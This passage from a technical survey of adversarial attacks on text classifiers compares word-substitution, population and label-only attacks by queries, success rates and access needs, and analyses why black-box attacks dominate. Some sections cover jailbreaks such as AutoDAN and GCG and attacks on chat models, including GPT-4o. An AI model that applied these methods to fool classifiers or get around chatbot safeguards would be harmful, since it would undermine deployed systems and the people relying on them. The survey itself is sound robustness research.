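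This takes more queries at the start but changes fewer words. With three candidates for each of the five content words, PWWS makes 26 queries before its first swap, whereas TextFooler needed 17 for the whole attack. In Ren and colleagues' test against a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS cut accuracy to 5.5% by changing 3.8% of the words, while ordering the words by saliency alone left accuracy at 9.6% and changed 14.4% of them.

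PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another. It chooses a common name that does not occur in texts of the correct class, so it needs a collection of labelled texts as well as queries.

Synonym lists ignore context, so a list may offer "broke" for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", an example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020). The BAE attack keeps the deletion ranking but uses BERT, a masked language model, to suggest words that fit the sentence, such as "terrible". A word can fit and still reverse the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "the food was good", so BAE also filters candidates by sentence similarity.

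BAE can also insert words next to an important one, which lowered accuracy more than replacing words did. A BERT classifier started at 96% accuracy on Amazon reviews. TextFooler reduced that to 30%. BAE reduced it to 36% using only replacements, 20% using only insertions, and 11% when it could use either. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacements did poorly because the model suggesting them and the model under attack both started from the same BERT.

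People found BAE's replacements more natural than TextFooler's. On one dataset, they rated BAE's 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler's and 4.26 for unaltered texts. Adding an insertion after each replacement lowered BAE's human rating to 3.71, even though it raised the automatic similarity score.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also generates replacements with a masked language model, but it ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it. Either way, the target model reads a damaged sentence during the ranking. Maheshwary and colleagues object that a drop in confidence may then come from the damage rather than from the loss of that particular word.

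### Searching with a population

A wider search can recover combinations that a greedy attack misses. It keeps many altered texts at once and lets them compete. In a genetic algorithm, each round has three steps:

- *Selection* picks two texts as parents, favouring those that have lowered the model's confidence most.
- *Crossover* builds a new text by taking each word from one parent or the other at random.
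- *Mutation* changes a word in the new text, so that the search does not only reshuffle what it already has.

A child may inherit "slim" from one parent and "unpolished" from the other, even though neither word flipped the label alone. Particle swarm optimisation, which Yuan Zang and another group adapted to text in 2020, also works with a population. Each text moves towards its own best version so far and towards the best text in the swarm by copying some of their words.

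The attacker has to query the target to learn how good each new text is. A population of 60 over 20 rounds takes 1,200 queries, plus any used to test candidates during mutation. Maheshwary and colleagues measured how many queries four attacks used on BERT with IMDB reviews.

| Attack | Search | Average queries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | population | 81,351 | 99.0% |
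| Genetic | population | 7,945 | 66.3% |
| PWWS | greedy | 1,584 | 97.5% |
| TextFooler | greedy | 1,130 | 98.8% |

Each attack used its own candidate set and limits, so the success rates do not show which search is best. Morris and colleagues found that under equal limits, the genetic search was only slightly more successful than TextFooler's.

### Starting from a text that already fools the model

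None of these attacks works if the service returns only a label, because deleting any single word from the ten-word review would leave the label unchanged. *TextDecepter* (2020) is an early label-only attack, developed because a model's owner can easily hide its confidence scores.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, reversed the direction of the search. Their attack, which later papers call HLBB, first damages the text heavily enough to fool the model and then repairs as much as it can:

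1. It replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one after another, until the label flips or it has changed 30% of the words.
2. It puts each original word back on its own and checks whether the model still errs. Among the words that pass, it restores those that bring back most of the meaning first, and stops before the label would return to the correct one.
3. It runs a genetic search for better synonyms at the positions that are still changed. Every text in the population must fool the model, and similarity to the original replaces confidence as the measure of quality.

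Suppose the random start changes "plot" to "storyline", "thin" to "slim" and "amateurish" to "unpolished" in the ten-word review, and the third swap flips the label. That takes three queries, and testing each original word takes three more. Restoring either "thin" or "amateurish" corrects the label, but restoring "plot" doesn't, so the attack keeps the original "plot". The genetic search can then replace "slim" with "slender". This start was lucky because it changed both of the words that mattered.

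Most of the improvement comes from undoing swaps. On IMDB reviews with BERT as the target, the random start changed 20.1% of the words, undoing swaps cut this to 6.0%, and the genetic search cut it to 3.1%. HLBB also reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, although it had access to less of the model's output. But HLBB can run for 100 rounds, while TextFooler stops once it has gone through its list of words.

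*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a label-only attacker can still learn which words matter. Changing one word in a normal text rarely flips the label, but changing one word in an adversarial text often flips it back. TextHacker uses the results of such changes to update a table of weights for every candidate word at every position. When it swaps one candidate for another and the model still gives the wrong label, the new word gains 0.5 and the old one loses 1, so the position's total weight falls by 0.5. If the swap restores the correct label, these changes reverse sign. In the example, restoring "plot" lowers the weight of its position, while restoring "thin" raises the weight of its own. The attack then concentrates its repairs on positions with low weights.

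With 2,000 queries per text, TextHacker made BERT misclassify 81.5% of IMDB reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. HLBB succeeded on 77.0% and changed 4.8%. The particle swarm and genetic attacks succeeded on only 60.3% and 50.9%, although they could read confidence scores, because 2,000 queries were too few for them. Without its table of weights, TextHacker still succeeded on 79.6% but changed 6.2% of the words, so the table mostly reduces the number of edits. Yu and colleagues also tested Amazon's commercial sentiment service, where TextHacker succeeded on 15 of 20 reviews and HLBB on 13.

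*LBA* targets much smaller query budgets. It repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes a new synonym there. Before querying the model, it estimates how promising the proposal is from the quality of the text and how often changes at that position have fooled the model. It usually skips weak proposals, and it can return to any position later, which a greedy repair cannot do. In the comparison below, every attack on BERT gets the same number of queries. The label-only attacks all use the same random start, so they share one success rate.

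| Texts and budget | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed | Label-only: success | HLBB: words changed | *LBA*: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| MR, 150 queries | 73.2% | 14.9% | 94.6% | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 40.3% | 3.1% | 87.3% | 22.9% | 4.2% |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 75.0% | 5.4% | 93.3% | 18.8% | 3.7% |

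TextFooler does badly here because it uses its first queries to rank words, so it may run out of queries before it finds a text that fools the model. A label-only attack finds one almost at once and uses the remaining queries to improve it. Many of those successes are doubtful, though. When volunteers labelled MR reviews altered with 100 queries each, their answers matched the original label for only 62.8% of HLBB's texts and 70.4% of LBA's. On the longer IMDB reviews, with 700 queries each, the figures were 64.4% and 90.6%.

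The method also works on chat models. With 50 queries per MR review, *LBA* succeeded on 96.6% of texts against Vicuna, 89.6% against LLaMA 2 and 71.7% against GPT-4o, where it had to change about a fifth of the words. *PivotAttack* tests label-only attacks on the newer Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, and its baselines still include HLBB and TextHacker.

### Cutting the number of queries

These attacks need so many queries that *SEP-Attack* (2026) still describes the number as hard to achieve in real applications. One way to save queries is to do part of the ranking on the attacker's own computer. Maheshwary and colleagues train a separate model that gives each word an attention score, a measure of how much weight the model puts on that word. Scoring a text this way needs no queries to the target. To attack a classifier of film reviews, they train this model on restaurant reviews.

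The attack then estimates how much replacing a word could lower the model's confidence, without testing every synonym. It turns each altered text into an embedding and records which side of each of five random planes the embedding falls on. This sorts the texts into at most 2^5 = 32 groups, and similar texts usually end up together. The attack queries one text from each group, takes the largest drop in confidence, and multiplies it by the word's attention score to rank the word. If 50 synonyms fall into six groups, ranking that word takes six queries instead of 50.

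Maheshwary and colleagues report that their method needs 75% fewer queries on average, but the reduction depends heavily on the attack they compare it with. For BERT on IMDB, when it used the same candidate set as the attack it was compared with, their method needed 99% fewer queries than the particle swarm attack, 64% fewer than PWWS and 34% fewer than TextFooler. Its success rate was within two percentage points of theirs in each comparison.

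TextFooler uses most of its queries to test replacement words, and *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces that number. Its attack records how much each replacement lowered the model's confidence in earlier texts with the same label. When a word appears again, the attack picks one of its past replacements as a benchmark and queries only the candidates whose recorded effect was significantly larger in a statistical test. For example, it stops trying "clumsy" for "amateurish" if that replacement has hardly ever worked. This reduced queries by 32.6% on average, but it cannot help with the first text or with words the attack has not processed before.

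*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) reduces the number of queries used for ranking words. BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn and checks which removal lowers the model's confidence more. It then splits that half in the same way, and continues until one word is left. Each split takes two queries, so finding a word in a text of *n* words takes about 2 log₂ *n* queries instead of *n*. This saves little on the ten-word review, which needs six to eight queries instead of ten. On IMDB, finding a word took 17.2 queries on average, compared with 230.6 for deleting every word in turn. BinarySelect stores the results of earlier splits, so further words take fewer queries, and finding ten words took 57.

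BinarySelect often finds a different word from the one that deletion would rank first. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the top word from the full ranking was not among BinarySelect's first ten, so its attacks are weaker. Ghosh and Rusert compared the two methods in an attack on BERT that replaces at most 15 words with WordNet synonyms. The last column shows the number of queries per broken text, which is the average number of queries divided by the attack success rate.

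| Texts | Ranking | Average queries | Accuracy under attack | Queries per broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Every word | 222 | 47.2% | about 420 |
| Yelp | BinarySelect | 150 | 52.6% | about 320 |
| IMDB | Every word | 317 | 54.4% | about 710 |
| IMDB | BinarySelect | 173 | 70.0% | about 610 |
| AG News | Every word | 125 | 62.6% | about 340 |
| AG News | BinarySelect | 127 | 64.4% | about 360 |

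On IMDB, BinarySelect cuts queries per attempt by 45% but queries per broken text by only about 15%. On the short AG News items it saves nothing. When an attack has to change many words, BinarySelect can use more queries than the full ranking, because it queries the larger pieces of text as well as the single words. With no cap on replacements, an attack on DistilBERT with IMDB reviews averaged 526 queries with BinarySelect and 407 with the full ranking. Ghosh and Rusert calculated that an attacker who knew in advance how many words had to change in each text could choose the better ranking method each time and lower the average to 341. Attackers don't know that number beforehand, so *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) explores practical ways to combine the two rankings.

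## Which attacks need what, and how uneven is the count?

The clearest way to sort attacks is by what they need from the target model while they run. HotFlip needs gradients, TextFooler needs confidence scores, and HLBB needs only predicted labels. Some attacks need nothing from the model, and a few have two versions with different needs.

*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) labelled 15 attacks this way and built them into an open-source toolkit. Not all of them replace words. VIPER swaps characters for similar-looking ones, while SEA and SCPN paraphrase whole sentences. Universal adversarial triggers (UAT) are short sequences that cause errors in many different texts, and TextBugger mixes misspellings with word replacements. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) later introduced an attack that moves embeddings along the gradient, then picks the nearest entry from a list of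 typos, synonyms and words with similar BERT embeddings.

| Attack | Year | What it changes | What it reads from the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 2017 | Characters or words | Gradients |
| UAT | 2019 | Characters or words | Gradients |
| GBDA | 2021 | Words | Gradients |
| TextGrad | 2022 | Words | Gradients |
| SemAttack | 2022 | Characters or words | Gradients |
| MANGO | 2023 | Words | Gradients |
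| Liang and colleagues' attack | 2017 | Characters and words | Gradients or scores, in two versions |
| TextBugger | 2019 | Characters and words | Gradients or scores, in two versions |
| DeepWordBug | 2018 | Characters | Scores |
| Genetic attack | 2018 | Words | Scores |
| PWWS | 2019 | Words | Scores |
| TextFooler | 2020 | Words | Scores |
| BAE | 2020 | Words | Scores |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2020 | Words | Scores |
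| Particle swarm attack | 2020 | Words | Scores |
| SEA | 2018 | Sentences | Labels |
| HLBB | 2020 | Words | Labels |
| T-PGD | 2021 | Words | Labels (its gradients come from a surrogate) |
| TextHacker | 2022 | Words | Labels |
| LBA | 2026 | Words | Labels |
| SCPN | 2018 | Sentences | Nothing |
| VIPER | 2019 | Characters | Nothing |

Zeng and colleagues assigned the labels for UAT, TextBugger, DeepWordBug, SEA, SCPN, VIPER and the genetic and particle swarm attacks. The labels for the two versions of Liang and colleagues' attack follow a reading list by Qi, Yang and Zang, *Must-read Papers on Textual Adversarial Attack and Defense*, and the other labels follow the papers that introduced the attacks. These attacks are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so their proportions don't indicate those of the field as a whole.

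### Attacks that fit more than one label

Researchers disagree about whether TextBugger is a black-box or white-box attack. *destroR* describes it as effective in both settings. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses it as the example of a white-box attack, while the TextAttack library includes only the black-box version. *TCAB* uses both versions and counts them as two attacks. A count of attacks can therefore include TextBugger as black-box, white-box, or both.

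Some attacks, such as T-PGD, use the gradients of a surrogate model instead of the target's. They are black-box if classified by the information they get from the target, and white-box if classified by how they work. Wang and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made with one model's gradients on other models. The same altered text is then part of a white-box attack on the first model and a black-box attack on the others.

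Yotam Gil and colleagues published DistFlip in 2019. They trained a network to imitate HotFlip's edits, so DistFlip needs gradients during development but not when it attacks. Qi and colleagues label it "blind", meaning that it needs no information about the target.

The word "gradient" in a title can also mislead. The subtitle of LeapAttack (2022) mentions gradient-based optimisation, but the attack is label-only. It estimates a useful direction from the labels the target returns and never reads the target's gradient.

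AutoDAN's classification is disputed for a different reason. AutoDAN is a jailbreak, an attack that tries to make a chatbot answer a request it should refuse. It searches much as a genetic algorithm does, keeping the prompts that make a harmful reply most likely. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, class it as white-box alongside GCG, a jailbreak that uses gradients to choose the tokens it adds to a prompt. They define white-box attacks as those that use "gradients or logits", where logits are the raw scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) instead counts attacks that read logits as black-box.

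AutoDAN needs no gradients, so it is a score-based attack under the second definition. There is still a practical case for calling it white-box, because the attacker has to find out how likely the target is to give one particular reply. Anyone with the weights can compute this, but a chat service that returns only its own text doesn't reveal it.

### Counting methods

Attacks are easiest to count in toolkits, where each one is a separate program. The *TextAttack* library (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) launched with 16 attacks, of which only HotFlip used gradients. It now has 24, and the only other one that uses gradients is A2T, which uses them to decide which words to replace first.

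Reading lists and surveys cover more of the literature. A version of Qi and colleagues' list that runs to 2021 labels 52 attack papers by the access each attack needs. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) surveys attacks and defences published between 2018 and 2024. The small comparison below covers only the first eleven attacks in that survey's table.

| Source | What is counted | White-box only | Both, or unclear | Black-box only | Black-box per white-box |
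|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack at launch | 16 attacks | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15.0 |
| TextAttack now | 24 attacks | 2 | 0 | 22 | 11.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 15 attacks | 3 | 1 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Qi and colleagues | 52 papers | 13 | 5 | 34 | 2.6 |
| Shaw and colleagues, first eleven | 11 papers | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.3 |

Black-box attacks outnumber white-box attacks in every row, but the ratio varies more than tenfold. TextAttack's ratio is the most extreme, partly because the library has only black-box versions of TextBugger and of Seq2Sick, an attack on models that translate or summarise text. According to the library's documentation, the original Seq2Sick is white-box. If both attacks were classified by their papers instead, 13 of the 16 attacks at launch would be purely black-box, rather than 15.

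The library also counts variants separately. Its 24 attacks include three versions of the genetic attack, as well as adaptations for French, Spanish and Chinese. An easily varied family of black-box attacks can therefore raise the total without adding many new ideas.

These sources are not independent either, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate counts would be. Nine of the 15 attacks in OpenAttack were also in TextAttack, and Fanchao Qi and Yuan Zang worked on both OpenAttack and the reading list.

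Qi and colleagues' list is the most informative of the four because it is the longest and counts papers. Of its 34 purely black-box papers, 19 describe attacks that read scores, five describe attacks that read only labels, and nine describe attacks that need nothing from the target. The remaining paper, Jia and Liang's work on distracting sentences, has versions at all three levels. Some of the nine are fixed collections of difficult sentences rather than attacks in the usual sense. Without the nine, the list has 25 black-box papers and 13 white-box ones, and the ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.9.

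The imbalance also depends on what the attack changes. These figures count a paper as using gradients if at least one version of its attack does:

- *Sentences:* 3 of 15 papers use gradients.
- *Words:* 9 of 25.
- *Characters:* 1 of 5.
- *More than one of these:* 5 of 7.

White-box papers made up 6 of 16 in 2018, 6 of 14 in 2019 and 4 of 16 in 2020. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but there is no sign that white-box work was catching up.

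The classifications of individual attacks are less reliable than the totals. Ten of the first eleven attacks in Shaw and colleagues' table are also on Qi and colleagues' list, and the two sources agree on seven. They disagree about Seq2Sick and an attack on translation systems by Wei Zou and colleagues. Shaw and colleagues call both white-box, but Qi and colleagues say the first uses the model's scores and the second only its labels. Qi and colleagues list the tenth attack in both white-box and black-box versions, while Shaw and colleagues give the attacker's knowledge as "binary". Their text uses that word for attacks on classifiers with two labels, so it doesn't describe the attacker's access.

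TextAttack's note on Seq2Sick supports Shaw and colleagues' label for that attack. Even if they are right about both disputed labels, Qi and colleagues' list would still have 32 black-box papers and 15 white-box ones. Two disputes among the nine labels that can be compared is a high rate, but the errors would have to run mostly in one direction to reverse the black-box majority.

Evidence on the most recent work is less systematic. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* describes recent research as focused on black-box attacks, and several new attacks on classifiers, including LBA, *PivotAttack* and *OASIS* (2026), are label-only. That is a marked change from 2022, when Yu and colleagues called the label-only setting "rarely investigated". But white-box methods such as TextGrad and MANGO have continued to appear, so these examples cannot establish a new ratio of black-box to white-box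 work.

### Counting reported results

The imbalance is far smaller in a much broader dataset. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) collected published results to help organisations estimate the risk of attacks on their machine-learning systems. About 55% of their language-processing records describe black-box attacks, while about 55% of their computer-vision records describe white-box attacks. White-box attacks make up 52% across all fields, but that figure mostly reflects data other than text, since computer vision alone accounts for 56% of the publications.

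A 55% share means 1.2 black-box records for every white-box one, while Qi and colleagues' list has 2.6 black-box papers for every white-box one. The ratios may differ partly because Shapira and colleagues create a separate record for each combination of attack type and field, rather than one per paper. A paper that tests a white-box and a black-box version on both text and images produces four records, two of them in language processing.

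This way of counting brings the ratio of the totals closer to one, since every paper with both versions adds one record to each side, but the effect is modest. Counting the five papers with both versions on Qi and colleagues' list this way would give 39 black-box entries and 18 white-box ones, a ratio of 2.2. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the choice of papers or the kinds of attack included.

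Shapira and colleagues searched selected conferences and journals for papers published since 2010, while Qi and colleagues picked papers they considered essential reading. *FRAME* also covers attacks other than adversarial examples, including data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data; model extraction, in which the attacker copies a model by studying its answers; and membership inference, in which the attacker tries to discover whether a particular text was in the training data.

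Privacy attacks cannot change the black-box share in language processing much. Attacks on integrity, which make a model give wrong outputs, account for 94% of the records, and most of the rest concern privacy. The black-box share among integrity attacks would be 52% (49/94) if all of the other 6% were black-box, and 59% (55/94) if none were. Poisoning attacks are harder to separate out, because they can also be attacks on integrity.

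The labels are another source of error. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract the details from each paper, and a second prompt to correct unclear entries. They checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. The score covers the whole record, so it doesn't show how often the access label was wrong. The sample also came from every field. Computer vision and cybersecurity make up 77% of the publications, so if the records follow roughly the same pattern, at most about a dozen of the 50 concerned language.

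The effect of such errors depends on their direction. If the model mislabelled 20% of the records in each category as the other, the errors would pull the result towards an even split, and the true black-box share would be about 58%. But if it only mislabelled white-box attacks as black-box, errors in 5% of the language records would be enough to make an even split look like a 55% majority. The 55% figure is therefore compatible with a moderate imbalance or with none. The contrast with computer vision is somewhat more reliable because the same procedure produced both figures, though it could also be wrong if the extraction errors differ between fields.

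### Counting the attacks that researchers use

An attack that is listed once may be used in hundreds of experiments or in none. When Morris and colleagues launched TextAttack, they tested five of its attacks on a classifier of film reviews. Only one of the five, HotFlip, was white-box, so white-box attacks made up a fifth of the test but a sixteenth of the library. Zeng and colleagues tested all 15 attacks in their own library. They used the gradient version of TextBugger, which brought the number of white-box attacks to four. Wang and colleagues compared SemAttack with three earlier attacks, of which only HotFlip was white-box.

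Researchers who want to cover different types of attack need at least one white-box method, and HotFlip is that method in all three tests. White-box attacks can therefore be well represented in evaluations even when there are few white-box methods to choose from.

*TCAB* also allows a count of the texts that attacks produce. It collected about 1.5 million successful examples from twelve attacks against three models. Two of the attacks, HotFlip and one version of TextBugger, are white-box. They make up 17% of the attacks but produced about 337,000 of the examples, or 22%.

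The developers ran the attacks on different numbers of texts, so the larger share is not evidence that white-box attacks work better. On one set of film reviews, HotFlip succeeded in 42% of attempts and contributed 39,500 examples, while TextFooler succeeded in 94% and contributed 5,500. That works out to about 94,000 attempts for HotFlip and 6,000 for TextFooler. A detector trained on *TCAB* would therefore train on many more of HotFlip's edits than one would expect from the two success rates.

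*TCAB* also labels five of the other ten attacks "grey-box" and five "black-box". It calls DeepWordBug grey-box and TextFooler black-box, although both read confidence scores. By these labels there are five black-box attacks and two white-box ones, but sorting by what the target reveals gives ten black-box and two white-box.

A single disputed label can change the count even more in a small evaluation. Coalson and Hong tested their chatbot defence against six jailbreaks. By their definition, two of these, GCG and AutoDAN, are white-box. If white-box covers only attacks that use gradients, only GCG qualifies, and the white-box share falls from a third to a sixth.

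## Why are most text attacks black-box?

There are four plausible reasons black-box attacks outnumber white-box ones: gradients are hard to use on text, real attackers rarely have a model's weights, query attacks are easier to set up, and query attacks often run faster. Papers usually assert such reasons in a sentence or two without measuring them, so testing them requires evidence that researchers collected for other purposes.

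### Gradients are hard to use on text

In their early survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) named two problems that attacks on images don't have. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts, and an attacker cannot directly compute a gradient with respect to a discrete input. They wrote that much research had gone into black-box attacks because white-box ones were so difficult. Only the second problem favours black-box methods, because black-box attacks such as TextFooler also have to check whether an altered text is close enough to the original.

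This explanation fits the early years, when HotFlip was the best-known gradient attack and did poorly in comparisons. It fits less well after 2021, when GBDA and then TextGrad got around the obstacle by optimising probabilities. TextGrad fooled BERT on 93.5% of the texts it attacked in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, yet many of the newest attacks on classifiers are still label-only. *SEP-Attack* still names discrete text and differences between tokenisers as obstacles, but it is discussing transfer, and an attacker who has the target's weights normally has its tokeniser too.

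Other fields offer a rough test of whether difficulty matters, and the pattern is what one would expect if it did. In the dataset that Shapira and colleagues compiled, images and speech have a white-box majority, and an attacker can change both by tiny amounts. Language, cybersecurity and computer networks have a black-box majority, reaching 60% for networks, and many small changes in these fields would produce an invalid input.

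Shapira and colleagues think the pattern may instead reflect how easily attackers can get models and data, which are more often proprietary in language and security. Their figures fit both explanations. But a lack of weights can't be stopping researchers from using gradients on text, because BERT, the target in most of the experiments described so far, is free to download. If access matters, it must be because researchers want to imitate attackers who lack it.

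### Real attackers rarely have the weights

Many researchers say most text attacks are black-box because white-box access is often impractical. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021) wrote that most studies of language models' robustness use black-box methods because knowledge of the target is hard to obtain, though they accepted that most white-box attacks are more effective. Ghosh and Rusert call white-box access possibly unrealistic for models deployed online, and *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* attributes the prominence of black-box attacks to their practicality.

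Some evidence from computer security supports them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who looked for real attackers who compute gradients and found none. But evidence from network security also counts against most black-box attacks. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector either, and the most practical attacks are simple blind changes, which need no access to the detector.

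*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides a rare measurement of how much access outsiders have to AI systems, based on a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Respondents generally reported that outsiders could either query the model and see its outputs or had no access to it. The survey covered many kinds of AI system, and the researchers recruited participants through social media, online groups and personal contacts, so the results may not be typical of text classifiers.

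Grosse and colleagues also concluded that black-box research assumes an impractical number of queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, note that a service may cap the rate of queries. Zhao and colleagues add that some defences try to detect attacks from the sequence of queries a user sends, so attacks that need many queries are easier to stop.

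Realism was probably not the main motive for studying black-box attacks, because researchers would then have concentrated early on attacks that need few queries and little output. The reading list by Qi and colleagues has far more papers on score-based attacks than on label-only ones, and the particle swarm attack became a standard baseline despite the enormous number of queries it needs. Some services do return scores, so score-based attacks aren't always unrealistic. Still, much of this research assumed that attackers couldn't see the weights but could make many queries and get detailed output.

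### When the weights are public

The claim that outsiders lack the weights is also becoming less true. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, a news article in The Record, Smalley (2026) says that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, used these models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

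According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a wire story on the same report, Airbnb's models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

An attacker who downloads one of these models can compute its gradients, but may not have the exact model the company runs. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also warn that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so an outsider may not know which weights to download. These companies also use the models mostly to write text, whereas GBDA and TextGrad attack classifiers.

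Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, measured how much partial access of this kind is worth. Their targets were classifiers that label memes as hateful or not from both the picture and the words. They counted how often changes to the picture flipped an answer that had been correct:

- An attacker with the full model flipped up to 98% of answers.
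- Some classifiers contained a public object detector that their developers had not retrained. An attacker with only that detector flipped 45%.
- An attacker who had the training data, but not the model, could train a similar classifier and flipped 44% on average.
- An attacker with only standard public image classifiers flipped 12–17%.

The second attack relies on the developers leaving the public component unchanged. When they had retrained the image component, the attacker needed the training data to do equally well. Customising a downloaded model may therefore give some protection, although the experiment used much older models and mostly tested changes to images. Access helped less with changes to the words. Edits guided by a similar classifier flipped 16–19% of answers, while random edits of the same size flipped 9–15%.

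White-box access is realistic when the target is an unmodified open-weight model that the attacker can identify. If the target has been customised, the attacker can use the original model's public weights as an unusually close surrogate.

### One interface for every classifier

Convenience may explain the prevalence of black-box text attacks more than researchers acknowledge. TextFooler needs a function that takes a text and returns confidence scores, and almost any classifier can provide one, whatever its architecture or tokeniser. This kind of attack can even target models without a useful gradient, such as decision trees.

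GBDA is much harder to move from one model to another. It needs a language model with the same vocabulary as the target, and its official code includes one only for BERT. When Hou and colleagues compared attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, they had to leave GBDA's results for the last two blank on all five datasets. Filling the gaps would have required training a suitable language model for each target. This incomplete comparison is stronger evidence of the difficulty than a remark in a paper's introduction.

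The restriction comes from GBDA's design and doesn't apply to every gradient attack. TextGrad ran on all three models because it takes its candidates from the masked language model that matches each target, and it can also use candidates from other sources. But it still needs the target's embeddings and gradients, which a query attack doesn't need.

Toolkits then turn convenient methods into standard ones. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* credits TextAttack, OpenAttack and a newer toolkit, PromptBench, with making comparisons reproducible and new attacks quick to add. Hou and colleagues were arguing for gradient methods, but even they compared TextGrad with only two gradient attacks and five query attacks, four of which they took directly from TextAttack. TextFooler also helped to generate AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts, so it influences even researchers who never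 run it.

TextAttack and OpenAttack both appeared in 2020, when most papers were already black-box, so they can help explain why the imbalance lasted but not how it started.

### Which kind is cheaper to run?

Speed is another practical reason to prefer query-based attacks. Hou and colleagues criticise GBDA for using a lot of computing power and memory. They also timed six attacks on SST-2, where texts average only 17 words.

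| Attack | What it uses | Average seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Queries | 1.03 |
| BAE | Queries | 1.15 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Queries | 1.69 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 3.65 |
| BBA | Queries | 9.41 |
| GBDA | Gradients | 11.44 |

TextGrad took about three and a half times as long as TextFooler, and GBDA about eleven times as long. But BBA, a query attack, was slower than TextGrad. It uses a statistical model to choose which texts to test, which saves queries, and therefore money when the target is a paid service, but takes time on the attacker's own computer.

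Query attacks need more queries for longer texts, whereas TextGrad makes 400 forward and 400 backward passes per start (20 steps of 20 samples) regardless of text length. Ghosh and Rusert worry that the computation query attacks need excludes researchers with few GPUs.

If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, one start of TextGrad takes as much computing as 1,200 queries. TextFooler averaged 166 queries on MR reviews and 1,134 on the much longer IMDB reviews. By this rough estimate, TextFooler needs much less computing than TextGrad on short texts and about the same on texts as long as an IMDB review. The estimate leaves out the other models that both attacks run. It also leaves out TextGrad's restarts, which would increase the text length at which the two attacks need equal computing.

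On a paid interface, a query attacker also pays for every attempt, while an attacker with the weights can do the whole search without contacting the service. Query attacks therefore take fewer resources mainly when the texts are short and the researcher owns the target, as in many published experiments. Even there, saving resources can't have been the deciding reason to use them, since researchers also adopted genetic and particle swarm attacks, which need far more queries than TextFooler.

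### The defender has the weights

Developers who test their own models have the weights and can use any attack, so the limits on outsiders' access don't apply to them. Many want to know how badly the model could fail. Developers of image classifiers commonly test them with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input along the gradient within a fixed limit. Hou and colleagues complain that tests of language models have relied on queries instead.

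Their experiments with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a model's training data, show that a narrow test can mislead. They trained versions of BERT on SST-2 and measured accuracy under several attacks.

| Training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | BAE | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| With TextFooler's examples | 88.2% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
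| With TextGrad's examples | 80.4% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 50.6% |

A developer who trained the model on TextFooler's examples and tested it only with TextFooler would think that accuracy under attack had tripled, from 16.0% to 49.7%. TextGrad, which uses gradients, lowers the same model's accuracy to 16.0%, but BAE and BERT-ATTACK, which use only queries, lower it to about 20%. Most of the false reassurance therefore came from testing the model on the attack it had trained against, rather than from leaving out gradient-based attacks.

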